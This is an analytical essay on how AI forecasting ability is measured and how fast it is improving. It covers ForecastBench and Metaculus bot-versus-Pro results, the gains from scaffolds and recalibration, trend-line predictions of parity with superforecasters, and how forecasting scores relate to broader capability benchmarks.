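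More seriously, the method handicaps newer models. They can plan their own searches, read the results and search again, but the fixed prompt gives them a ready-made summary. In autumn 2025, Metaculus also entered a modified bot that could search repeatedly. It came 10th, while the best standard bot came 14th. The restriction made little difference to 2024 models that were poor at using tools, so the series probably understates how much models have improved.

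ForecastBench's Baseline leaderboard is even stricter, since its models get no news. *The copier line* gives no reason for the plan to retire it, but the lack of news is a fair reason to stop treating these models as the best that AI can do. Retiring the leaderboard would still remove a useful control, because the Tournament leaderboard can't distinguish a better model from a better scaffold.

### How much a scaffold adds

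The clearest estimate of how much scaffolding adds comes from Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, where several developers built bots on GPT-5 and Metaculus ran a plain GPT-5 bot on the same questions. The five best scaffolds added between 5 and 11 peer points per question. Models improve by 0.9 points a month, so that gain equals 5.6 to 12.2 months of model progress, which Metaculus summarizes as about nine months. Luck probably raised the top five's scores somewhat, since they were the best of many bots, and a typical scaffold adds less than theirs did.

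Alexander's November 2026 estimate that general models lag specialised systems by six months doesn't necessarily mean that scaffolds have become less useful. The estimate was for products like ChatGPT and Claude, which already include some tools. A lag measured in months also shrinks when models improve faster. An eight-point gap takes about nine months to close at 0.9 points a month, but only about six at 1.3.

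Scaffolds made less difference at first. Metaculus's best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, then 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus thinks models have become better at using scaffolds. Another reason is that developers stopped using weaker models. By autumn 2025, 34 of 39 survey respondents were using a frontier model, and Metaculus concluded that scaffolding choices matter much more once everyone does. The later drop from 14th to 18th doesn't show that scaffolds improved further, because both places are at about the top 10% of the field, and the plain bot in spring ran on GPT-5.1 while most of the leading developers surveyed used GPT-5.4.

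Developers can also improve a scaffold without waiting for new events. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) credits most of the success of the company's bot to work on questions that had already resolved. The bot was then first of 163 in Metaculus's summer tournament. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

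### The same scaffold on three models

Murphy found that a scaffold doesn't add a fixed number of points to every model, so researchers can't simply subtract its effect. One part of Murphy's scaffold makes the model keep structured notes as it researches, with a current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. Murphy tested three models with and without these notes on the same ForecastBench questions and scored them on the Brier Index, where higher is better.

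| Model | Without notes | With notes | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | 73.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | 72.25 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | 70.76 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.002) |

GPT-5.4 had the best score without the notes and the worst with them. The intervals cover only the change within each model, so the reversed order is less certain than the gains for the two Gemini models. Still, adding Murphy's scaffold to every entry could change how a leaderboard ranks these models.

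Murphy doesn't know why the notes helped only the Gemini models. The notes also made those models more consistent. Across repeated runs on the same market question, the standard deviation of Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly.

Sometimes a scaffold helps just by getting a model to finish the task. Without the notes, another model, Kimi K2.5, submitted forecasts on only 6.2% of market questions, and Murphy's program entered a probability of 50% for the rest. With the notes, it submitted forecasts on 82.4%. Murphy left Kimi out of the comparison because its large gain reflected missing answers more than forecasting ability.

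### Search, extra runs and recalibration

Having search seems to matter more than which search engine is used. According to Metaculus, the AIA Forecaster's Brier score in its live test was 3.6 times worse without search. Its score without search works out to about 0.36, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, although the test had only 64 questions.

In spring 2026, Metaculus ran the model DeepSeek-R1 with 11 search setups. The bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 points and the one using AskNews averaged 3.23, a difference far too small to show which was better. The bot with no research was not clearly worse than the one with AskNews. The benefit of search may therefore depend on how well the model uses what it finds.

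Surveys of developers suggest that more research and more computation help. In autumn 2025, prize winners made about 28 model calls per question, compared with about 7 for other entrants. However, only 10 respondents had not won a prize, and developers who make more calls probably also take more care over the rest of their bots. In the spring 2026 survey, Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots and found none clearly linked to performance after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was with using GPT-5.4 rather than with any feature of the scaffold.

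Recalibration, which the AIA Forecaster applies as its last step, takes less work than any other improvement. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts a probability p to its log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), multiplies by one number, adds another and converts the result back to a probability. The two numbers are fitted to the forecaster's past results.

When Metaculus applied this formula to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. Bastani and colleagues estimated the same gain from a year of model progress on ForecastBench. The questions were different, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it shows how much a formula can improve forecasts without adding any information about the world.

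Recalibration improves stronger models' forecasts less. Murphy found that recalibrating Kimi K2.5's forecasts with Platt scaling added 1.48 Brier Index points when the model had no market price and 0.72 when it had one. Murphy found no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Better evidence or a better reader

A system that does its own research can improve by finding better evidence or by drawing better conclusions from it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *AlphaBet*. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model whose weights are public, to search for news and forecast. They then gave the articles found by the original version and those found by the trained version, as separate sets, to four models that had to forecast without searching.

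The scores below are Brier scores summed over all possible answers, so they run from 0 to 2. A forecast that gives every answer the same probability scores 0.771.

| Model reading the articles | No articles | Original model's articles | Trained model's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, original | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
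| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

In this test, access to news articles improved the scores most, by 0.10 to 0.12. Replacing the original GLM-4.5-Air with GPT-5.6 Terra as the reader improved them by a further 0.07 to 0.08. Using the trained model's articles instead of the original's added only 0.011 to 0.016, although all four readers benefited.

The experiment may understate the value of good research because versions of one model gathered both sets of articles from the same news archive. A search tool that could reach other sources might have made a bigger difference.

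Training improved GLM-4.5-Air's forecasting score by about 0.06 when it was given articles and by 0.035 when it was not. More than half of the apparent improvement in reading may therefore come from better estimates of what usually happens, or better calibrated confidence, rather than a better understanding of the evidence.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Even with a search tool, a model chooses its searches based on what it learned in training. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of a backtest in which a model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The model searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign and listed whether his approach would change "if elected 2024" as an open question. A filter against leaks had also blocked two pages it tried to open.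 The model forecast a 20% chance, and the meeting didn't happen, so the forecast earned a very good Brier score of 0.04 even though the model's picture of events was about two years out of date.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024), the best-known study of ageing, introduced the Daily Oracle questions. It tested eight models, without search, on 31,510 news events between January 2020 and December 2024. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.68% to 50.74%, about the level of a coin toss. That is a drop of 14 percentage points, or 21.5% relative to the starting level, which is the figure often quoted. On four-choice questions, accuracy fell from 58.30% to 51.69%.

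Those figures overstate how quickly forecasting skill fades. The backtest began before most of the models' cutoffs, so the early questions partly tested memory. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, and two Mistral models refused often. Without those two, the yearly average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 66.7% in 2020 to 57.2% in 2024, a relative drop of 14%.

The results after the cutoffs are more relevant, but they vary by question type. GPT-4's accuracy on four-choice questions fell 18.5% per year after its cutoff, compared with 4.2% per year before it. On true-or-false questions, its accuracy declined more slowly after the cutoff than before.

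News articles made the models more accurate, but their accuracy still fell on newer questions. Most models did gradually worse even when Dai and colleagues gave them the article that contained the answer. The researchers suggest that the models' knowledge of names and events had gone out of date, which made newer text harder to interpret.

An old model is therefore a poor fixed reference point, because its decline makes newer models look better than they are, as also happens with the models that link ForecastBench's rounds. Metaculus limits the problem by counting only forecasts made within a year of a model's first one. GPT-4o's score of zero thus reflects how the model performed when Metaculus began running it, not how it performs in 2026, when it is outdated.

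### Smaller models trained to forecast

The strongest evidence against treating forecasting accuracy as a measure of general ability is that smaller models can match much larger ones after special training. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes the clearest case. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model earned rewards for good Brier scores.

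Mantic then tested it on questions from Metaculus's April to June 2025 tournament. On Metaculus's baseline scale, where always forecasting 50% scores 0, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and the other frontier models. Always forecasting 18.8%, the rate of "yes" answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Training increased the model's lead over that constant forecast by 44%. Training on yes-or-no questions gives little reason to expect better programming or mathematics, so the higher score is weak evidence of general progress.

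The scaffold mattered more than the training. Training raised the model's score by 7 points when it had Mantic's research and tools, and by 3 points when it didn't. The trained model on its own never reached the untrained model's score with research and tools. The result comes from a backtest by a company that sells forecasts, though all the models tested had knowledge cutoffs before the tournament began.

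Ye and colleagues found something similar when they trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events. On later events, from March to May 2026, training improved its score from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better), almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. Murphy's scaffold improved the untrained model only to 0.671. On a second set of questions, the trained model scored 0.528, still behind Claude's 0.497. It had trained with the same tools and news archive used in the test, which gave it an advantage over Claude.

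The result from Afifi and colleagues is weak because always answering 50% would have beaten every model they compared. That would have scored 0.25 (lower is better) on their 265 test questions. Their small model, trained on 2,113 earlier Polymarket questions, scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, and at about 5% of the cost. The questions were hard because they had excluded those with a market price below 10% or above 90%, but better forecasts were possible, since the market price, which the models weren't shown, scored 0.189. Training mainly made the small model less overconfident and stopped it from failing to answer, which it had done on 21% of questions.

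*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, is similarly cautious about another small model that matched the reported accuracy of larger ones. It concludes that a well-designed reward may partly make up for a model's smaller size, but that this is not yet established.

Live results would be better evidence. The forecasting company Lightning Rod (2026) reports that its Foresight-v3 model, which runs on a single graphics processor, ranked fourth on ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard in July 2026. This is only tentative evidence, because it comes from the developer and entries on that leaderboard see market prices. Murphy compared an earlier Foresight model with a program that used no language model and submitted the market price on market questions and historical frequencies on dataset questions. On the questions from November 2025, the program scored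 70.8 on the Brier Index and Foresight scored 69.3, a difference that could be due to chance. A small model can therefore get a respectable score on this test while adding little to market prices and historical frequencies.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to forecast also improves other abilities. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model called OpenForecaster on questions generated from daily news. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post about the project, the model became better calibrated on three tests of general and scientific knowledge. Its long-range forecasts also became more logically consistent overall. On one measure, violations fell by 75% for questions that joined two events with "and", but rose by 46% for questions about an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 100%.

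## Predicted dates for matching the best human forecasters

If AI forecasting improves at a steady rate, extending a straight line through past scores should show roughly when AI will match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus both published such dates while people were still ahead, and results from the second half of 2026 make it possible to check some of them.

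### The dates from ForecastBench

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated their estimated AI improvement of 0.016 Brier points a year to predict when AI would match the superforecasters' score. The institute updated the predicted date twice in the next five months.

| Published | Overall parity | 95% interval | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | June 2026 | March 2026 |
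| January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| March 2026, from Brier scores | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 | – | – |
| March 2026, from the Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 | – | – |

In October and January, the overall date was, surprisingly, later than the dates for both dataset questions and market questions. This is probably because overall parity requires a single system that is good at both kinds of question, and different models were best at each. In October, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions.

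The predicted date also moved back four months between January and March, although the best AI systems were 0.017 points behind the superforecasters both times. The institute recalculates its adjusted scores as questions resolve, and small changes in the scores can change the slope of a trend line fitted to only a few models.

### A line through a few record holders

To find the trend, the institute uses only models that were the best forecasters of their time. It plots their scores against time, fits a straight line and finds the date when the line reaches the superforecasters' score. Leaving out weaker models makes sense, because the score of a cheap model released in 2026 is weak evidence of how good AI can be, but doing so leaves very few points for fitting the line.

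GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an adjusted score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, had 0.101. A line through just those two scores reaches the superforecasters' 0.081 in about June 2026, five months before the date the institute published, which was calculated from all the record-holding models.

The predicted date can depend even more on which scores are used. On ForecastBench's leaderboard of 8 June 2025, only three models had set records. A line through their overall scores, which included provisional scores for unresolved questions, reached the superforecasters' level in December 2028. Using only resolved questions moved the date to May 2034.

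The published intervals are wide, but they leave out much of the uncertainty. Kučinskas and colleagues write that the intervals account for uncertainty in the fit of the line, but not for the possibility that progress will stop being linear. The linear trend must end eventually, because at 0.016 points a year the October line would reach a perfect score of zero around the end of 2031, and no forecaster can achieve that while events remain uncertain.

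These calculations are mechanical. For example, the October interval for market questions ran from March 2025 to December 2028, so it began seven months before publication, even though the superforecasters were still ahead in October.

### Why an index gives a different date

In March 2026, switching from Brier scores to the Brier Index moved the parity date from March to May 2027, without any change in the forecasts. A straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. This invented example has round numbers:

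| | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI, January 2024 | 0.1600 | 60 |
| Best AI, January 2025 | 0.1225 | 65 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0900 | 70 |
| AI's progress in one year | 0.0375 | 5 |
| Remaining gap | 0.0325 | 5 |
| Time to close the gap | 10.4 months | 12 months |

Steady improvement in Brier scores adds more and more points to the index, so a linear extrapolation of the index gives a later date (May) than a linear extrapolation of Brier scores (March). Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that progress was closer to linear on either scale, so the choice between the two dates was arbitrary. The two-month difference is small compared with the interval of about two years, but it grows when the extrapolation covers a longer period.

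### Metaculus's line for plain models

Metaculus drew a similar line through the scores of models that all use its standard prompt. In May 2026, the best of them was about 16 peer points behind the Pros, or roughly 18 months of progress at 0.9 points a month. Metaculus's extrapolation gave a date of about June 2027 for matching the Pros.

Systems with better tools should match the best human forecasters sooner. In early July, in a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander extended Metaculus's trend line to that month and added nine months of progress to account for a good scaffold. That put the best systems at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the top Pros. Closing the five-point gap would take about six months, until early 2027. Alexander noted that the nine-month figure was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it was too low.

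Extrapolations can be out of date on the day they appear, because tournament results take time to be published. When Alexander wrote, the latest published direct comparison with the Pros was a year old. The spring tournament had already finished, and its bot team had come within 1.25 points of the Pro team, but Metaculus did not publish that result until 2 September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

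### What people expected

Bastani and colleagues introduced their October estimate with a disagreement from a podcast. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The institute judged Cowen closer to right, because even if progress slowed, only a small gap would remain.

Expectations on forecasting platforms in mid-2025 depended heavily on how the question was worded. One market gave a 90% chance that an AI system would beat a team of human professionals in a tournament before 2030. A question about when a bot would be among the ten best accounts on a Metaculus leaderboard had a median answer of February 2028. The median was March 2031 for a question with much stricter criteria about when an AI would be better than humans at Metaculus forecasts.

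The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the fifth wave, published on 23 February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. All three dates were later than the one projected by the institute's trend line.

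In its blog post about the survey, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment objects that the post leaves out their reasons, and quotes them from the panel's full report. Many superforecasters expected an early date partly because they thought the test favoured AI. They pointed to its many data-heavy questions, AI's repeated attempts and the human scores from 2024. One superforecaster saw the score as a measure of how well a language model predicts in general, rather than as a specific comparison with superforecasters.

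These superforecasters could consistently predict an early date and have a low opinion of the test, because they were predicting results on a leaderboard, and someone who thinks a leaderboard favours AI should expect AI to win sooner. Their median is therefore poor evidence of when they expected AI to forecast as well as they do.

### Which predictions held

The results depend on what counts as matching people.

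| Prediction | Date | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench line, dataset questions (October 2025) | June 2026 | AI matched the superforecasters in May |
| ForecastBench line, market questions (October 2025) | March 2026 | One system ranked above the superforecasters at the end of June |
| ForecastBench line, market questions (January 2026) | August 2026 | The same result |
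| ForecastBench line, overall (October 2025) | November 2026 | Several systems were statistically level by July |
| Cowen | About 2026 to 2027 | Correct or slightly late, if parity is enough |
| Silver | About 2035 to 2040 | Far too late, if parity is enough |
| Superforecasters on the panel | 2028 | Open, because the question was about AI scoring better |
| Metaculus's line for plain models | June 2027 | Not yet due |

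The ForecastBench dates were fairly accurate. Of the two October dates for separate question types, one was a month late and the other about three months early. The overall date was four months later than the parity announcement.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that it could not distinguish the best systems from superforecasters, whereas the October line was a projection of when their scores would be equal. A system that is catching up becomes statistically indistinguishable before its score is equal, and earlier if the data are noisy. At 0.016 points a year, a system four months from equality is about 0.005 points behind, which is too little for ForecastBench to detect. The July result is therefore not evidence that progress had sped up since October. The institute's 16 July table, which de Neufville reproduces, still had the superforecasters' median in the top row.

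On Metaculus, the best bots had matched the Pros as a team by the summer 2026 tournament, but Wilson still found four individual Pros ahead of every bot. Cowen's prediction has not yet come true if it requires a bot to match the best individual or to win clearly. No public test yet meets Good Judgment's higher standard, which is a contest against full teams that update their forecasts.

In November, Alexander expected general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude to match top humans by the end of the year. On Metaculus's line, plain models reach that level in the middle of 2027. These forecasts could both be right, since ordinary chatbots have search tools that the plain models lack.

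### How much a correct date proves

The October line gave roughly the right date, but part of the progress came from methods it did not cover. Bastani and colleagues had fitted it to models with basic prompts and no access to news, while the leading systems in July searched for information and combined several forecasts. Bastani and colleagues report that reviewing forecasts that differed a lot from the market price improved the score of an earlier version of Cassi's system by almost 0.01 points. That is about seven months of progress at the October rate.

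If good tools put models nine months ahead, as Metaculus estimates, plain models would reach the July level in about April 2027. The October forecast would then have been five months too early for the kind of model it described. This conversion is rough because Metaculus measured the nine months on its own questions. April 2027 would be within the forecast's interval, but that interval covers almost all of 2026 and 2027.

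If AI matches the best human forecasters within the institute's interval of about two years, that will be some evidence that AI progress follows a steady trend, but the interval is wide enough that unpredictable jumps could also explain the result. Suppose someone in October 2025 considers the two explanations equally likely. A steady trend gives a 95% chance of parity within the interval. If jumps could bring parity at any time in the next five years with equal probability, the chance is about 40%. Parity within the interval should then raise the probability of a steady trend from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%.

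The same method would have failed badly on Metaculus's comparison with the Pros. A straight line through the bot team's first four scores, from July 2024 to June 2025, falls by 3.5 points a quarter and reaches about −30 in early 2026. Metaculus reported an actual score of −1.25. Much of the early decline was probably noise, which is a good reason to distrust any trend based on four points, even one that later turns out to be right.

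AI would also have reached parity in 2026 if its forecasting ability were leveling off at the human level. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that people are already close to the best possible accuracy because such events are so unpredictable. The 2026 results are consistent with this prediction, since AI has caught up without taking a clear lead.

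De Neufville argues that AI systems can probably still improve at forecasting because they have flaws that look fixable, such as failing to read some web pages that people can read. Fixing that flaw would raise accuracy only if those pages contained information that mattered to the forecast.

The two views lead to different predictions for 2027. If the October line continued until November 2027, the best AI would score about 0.065, compared with the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). That lead would be nearly as large as the one superforecasters had over AI in early 2026. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AI would have little or no lead in forecasting elections and wars. In July 2026, Alexander expected to have a good idea of which view was right within a year and a decisive answer within two.

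## Forecasting accuracy beside other measures of AI progress

Forecasting scores are a sign of general AI progress only if models that forecast well also tend to do other things well. Forecasting requires a mix of skills, which is a reason to expect this, and researchers can check it by comparing models' scores on different tests.

### Arena ratings and training compute

Karger and colleagues compared models' Brier scores in the first ForecastBench results with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The correlation was −0.68 (p = 0.003). Lower Brier scores are better, so the models that people preferred also tended to forecast more accurately. The correlation between Brier scores and the logarithm of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, was −0.67 (p = 0.046).

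Both figures are imprecise. The study tested 17 models, but the p-value for compute implies that only about nine were in that comparison. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from almost zero to −0.92. The fitted line for Arena ratings accounts for only 47% of the variation in Brier scores.

A correlation like this can also arise just because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations for this reason. The same models' scores on writing limericks would probably have correlated with forecasting accuracy too.

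Karger and colleagues extended both fitted lines to the superforecasters' score. They projected that models could match it at an Arena rating of about 1406 (95% interval 1346 to 1633), or with about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute (9.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.7 × 10²⁸).

The central projection, that models would match superforecasters at an Arena rating of 1406, was too low. The leading models passed 1406 in early 2025, but that October Bastani and colleagues still put the best model 0.020 Brier points behind the superforecasters. Models matched the superforecasters in July 2026, with the help of search tools and combined forecasts. The line as printed in the paper reaches the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.096 at a rating of about 1376, which would be even further off. Arena ratings are also relative to other ranked models, so 1406 may not mean the same thing from one year to the next.

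The compute projection is harder to check, because developers seldom publish their training compute and the top of the interval is about 900 times the bottom. It also leaves out improvements in training methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 would need 1/36 of the compute required in 2024 for the same ability. Models could then match superforecasters with about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations instead of the projected 6.5 × 10²⁶.

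### Forecasting and general capability

Ho and colleagues also provide a better yardstick than Arena ratings or compute. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. On a benchmark with an α of 2, a year of that improvement would raise a model's score from 50% to 75%.

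Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies this method to 41 benchmarks. A single scale fits the data fairly well because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as coding and mathematics.

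Forecasting fits this pattern moderately well. In their June study, Lee and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.68 between the index and ForecastBench's dataset scores across 23 models. In November, they found a correlation of 0.62 for overall ForecastBench scores across 17 models, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.88. These figures are close to the typical correlation between two benchmarks from different categories, but a little low for a correlation with an index, which averages out much of the noise in individual tests.

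One possible reason is that the 17 models had similar forecasting scores, from 54.6 to 61.1 on the Brier Index, so a little luck could change their order. Another is that ForecastBench scores can depend on things other than general ability. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and o3 scored 2.51, a gap equal to about nine months of progress. Yet in October 2025 GPT-4.5 was ahead of o3 on ForecastBench, helped by the market prices in its prompt. Small models trained to forecast are another exception.

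### Is there a separate forecasting skill?

If forecasting were a distinct skill, models' scores on different forecasting tests should correlate more strongly than general capability can explain. The November study compared ForecastBench with Metaculus's leaderboard for models given a standard prompt, and with Prophet Arena, which uses events from the prediction market Kalshi. The Metaculus and Prophet Arena rankings had a correlation of 0.86. ForecastBench correlated less with both, at 0.77 with Metaculus and 0.60 with Prophet Arena.

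Lee and colleagues used partial correlations to estimate how much of the agreement between model rankings comes from general capability. This method removes the part of each ranking that the Capabilities Index predicts, then measures whether what remains is correlated. The correlations between the rankings from their three simulations fell from 0.68–0.82 to 0.14–0.43 after this adjustment, and none was clearly different from zero. Most of the agreement between the simulations could therefore be predicted from the models' other test scores.

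The index may still miss some forecasting skill. The study's combined simulation score had a partial correlation of 0.59 with the Metaculus leaderboard, but the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.88. With ForecastBench, the partial correlation was −0.25, and its interval also included zero. The sample of about 20 models is too small to determine whether the index misses such skill.

This supports using forecasting to measure general progress, but if someone already knows a model's score on the index, its forecasting score adds little information about its general ability. Forecasting would be more useful if it improved before other abilities did.

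### Did forecasting improve first?

Finding out which ability improved first requires comparing trends over time, because correlations across models can't show the order. One of the most closely watched trends comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It also publishes a stricter version with an 80% success rate. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

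FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems with answers a computer can check, provides another comparison. Epoch AI and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, give the best scores at different dates.

| | Forecasting | Software tasks | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best models level with the general public on ForecastBench | – | 2%, then 24% with o3 |
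| Spring 2025 | Bots 20.03 points behind Metaculus's Pros | About 1 hour at 50% success | – |
| Winter 2025–26 | Best AI 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters | – | 40% |
| Spring 2026 | Bots 1.25 points behind the Pros | 3 hours at 80% success | – |
| Summer 2026 | Parity on ForecastBench, and bots 0.26 points behind the Pros | – | 94% by September |
| November 2026 | – | Up to 27 hours at 50% success, on new and harder tasks | – |

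If forecasting were a leading indicator, forecasting scores would have started improving faster or slower some months before the other trends changed pace. For example, if time horizons began to grow faster in January 2025, forecasting scores might have begun to improve faster in mid-2024. A stricter test would be to predict time horizons six months ahead, first from past time horizons alone and then from past forecasting scores as well. Forecasting would count as a leading indicator only if adding its scores made the predictions more accurate.

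One change of speed in the data came too early for forecasting results to show it. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, describes time horizons as following a faster trend from 2024 onwards. ForecastBench and Metaculus's bot tournaments only produced their first results that year, so neither had an earlier trend to compare against.

The bots made no measurable progress against the Pros between July 2024 and June 2025, even as mathematics scores rose sharply. They then closed the gap within about nine months. Forecasting seems to have lagged mathematics rather than led it, but noise and bot makers' reluctance to pay for the best models may have hidden an earlier improvement.

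ForecastBench's trend was steadier, with scores improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year up to October 2025. This linear trend can describe the same progress as time horizons that double every few months. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicted the logarithm of time horizons well (R² = 0.85). On their fitted line, each 0.55-unit gain in capability multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. Steady yearly gains in capability therefore correspond to exponential growth in time horizons, and they could also produce steady gains in Brier scores.

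The data best fit forecasting improving alongside other AI abilities, or slightly after them. FrontierMath scores had already risen from 2% to 40% while the best forecasting systems were still less accurate than people. AI matched superforecasters in July and solved a Millennium Problem in September, but this doesn't show that forecasting improved ahead of other abilities, because the two milestones are unrelated and a different choice of milestones would reverse the order.

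### Forecasts about AI itself

Even if forecasting scores give no early warning, people could ask good forecasters directly what AI will do next. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

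A forecaster can miss one of the most important AI developments of the year and still have an excellent record. A 5% forecast for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.9025, close to the worst possible, but in a test with 500 questions it adds only 0.0018 to the average.

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" and writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. Todd's October review gives more examples, including some of Todd's own forecasts.

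| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
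| When AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

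Other forecasters did well on AI in 2025. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI results for the end of that year. Their median forecast for the top FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. They were also close on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, but too high on the programming test SWE-Bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Their biggest miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined yearly rate of $16 billion, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. The respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

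### Why a good record may not carry over

Forecasters can earn a good record by expecting little to change. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of a worldwide catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until the catastrophe happens, someone who always forecasts 0% will have a slightly better record than someone who correctly forecasts 2%. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 82% (0.98¹⁰), so a decade of results would probably favour the worse forecaster. The post also suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of relatively slow technological change.

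Todd's mistakes were more specific. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI progress would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older, slower one. Todd often forecast a number halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd also misjudged how quickly low scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who treats the first rise as a gain of two percentage points will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

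Yet trusting growth would cause errors elsewhere. In the study by Merrill and colleagues, more capable models did worse on epidemics and hyperinflation because they expected rapid growth to continue for too long. For Covid-19 cases, warning them that the trend might not continue didn't help, but telling them which country the figures came from and when the figures began did. More capable models then made better forecasts. No rule about trends works for every subject, so a forecaster needs to know which kind of growth is likely to stop.

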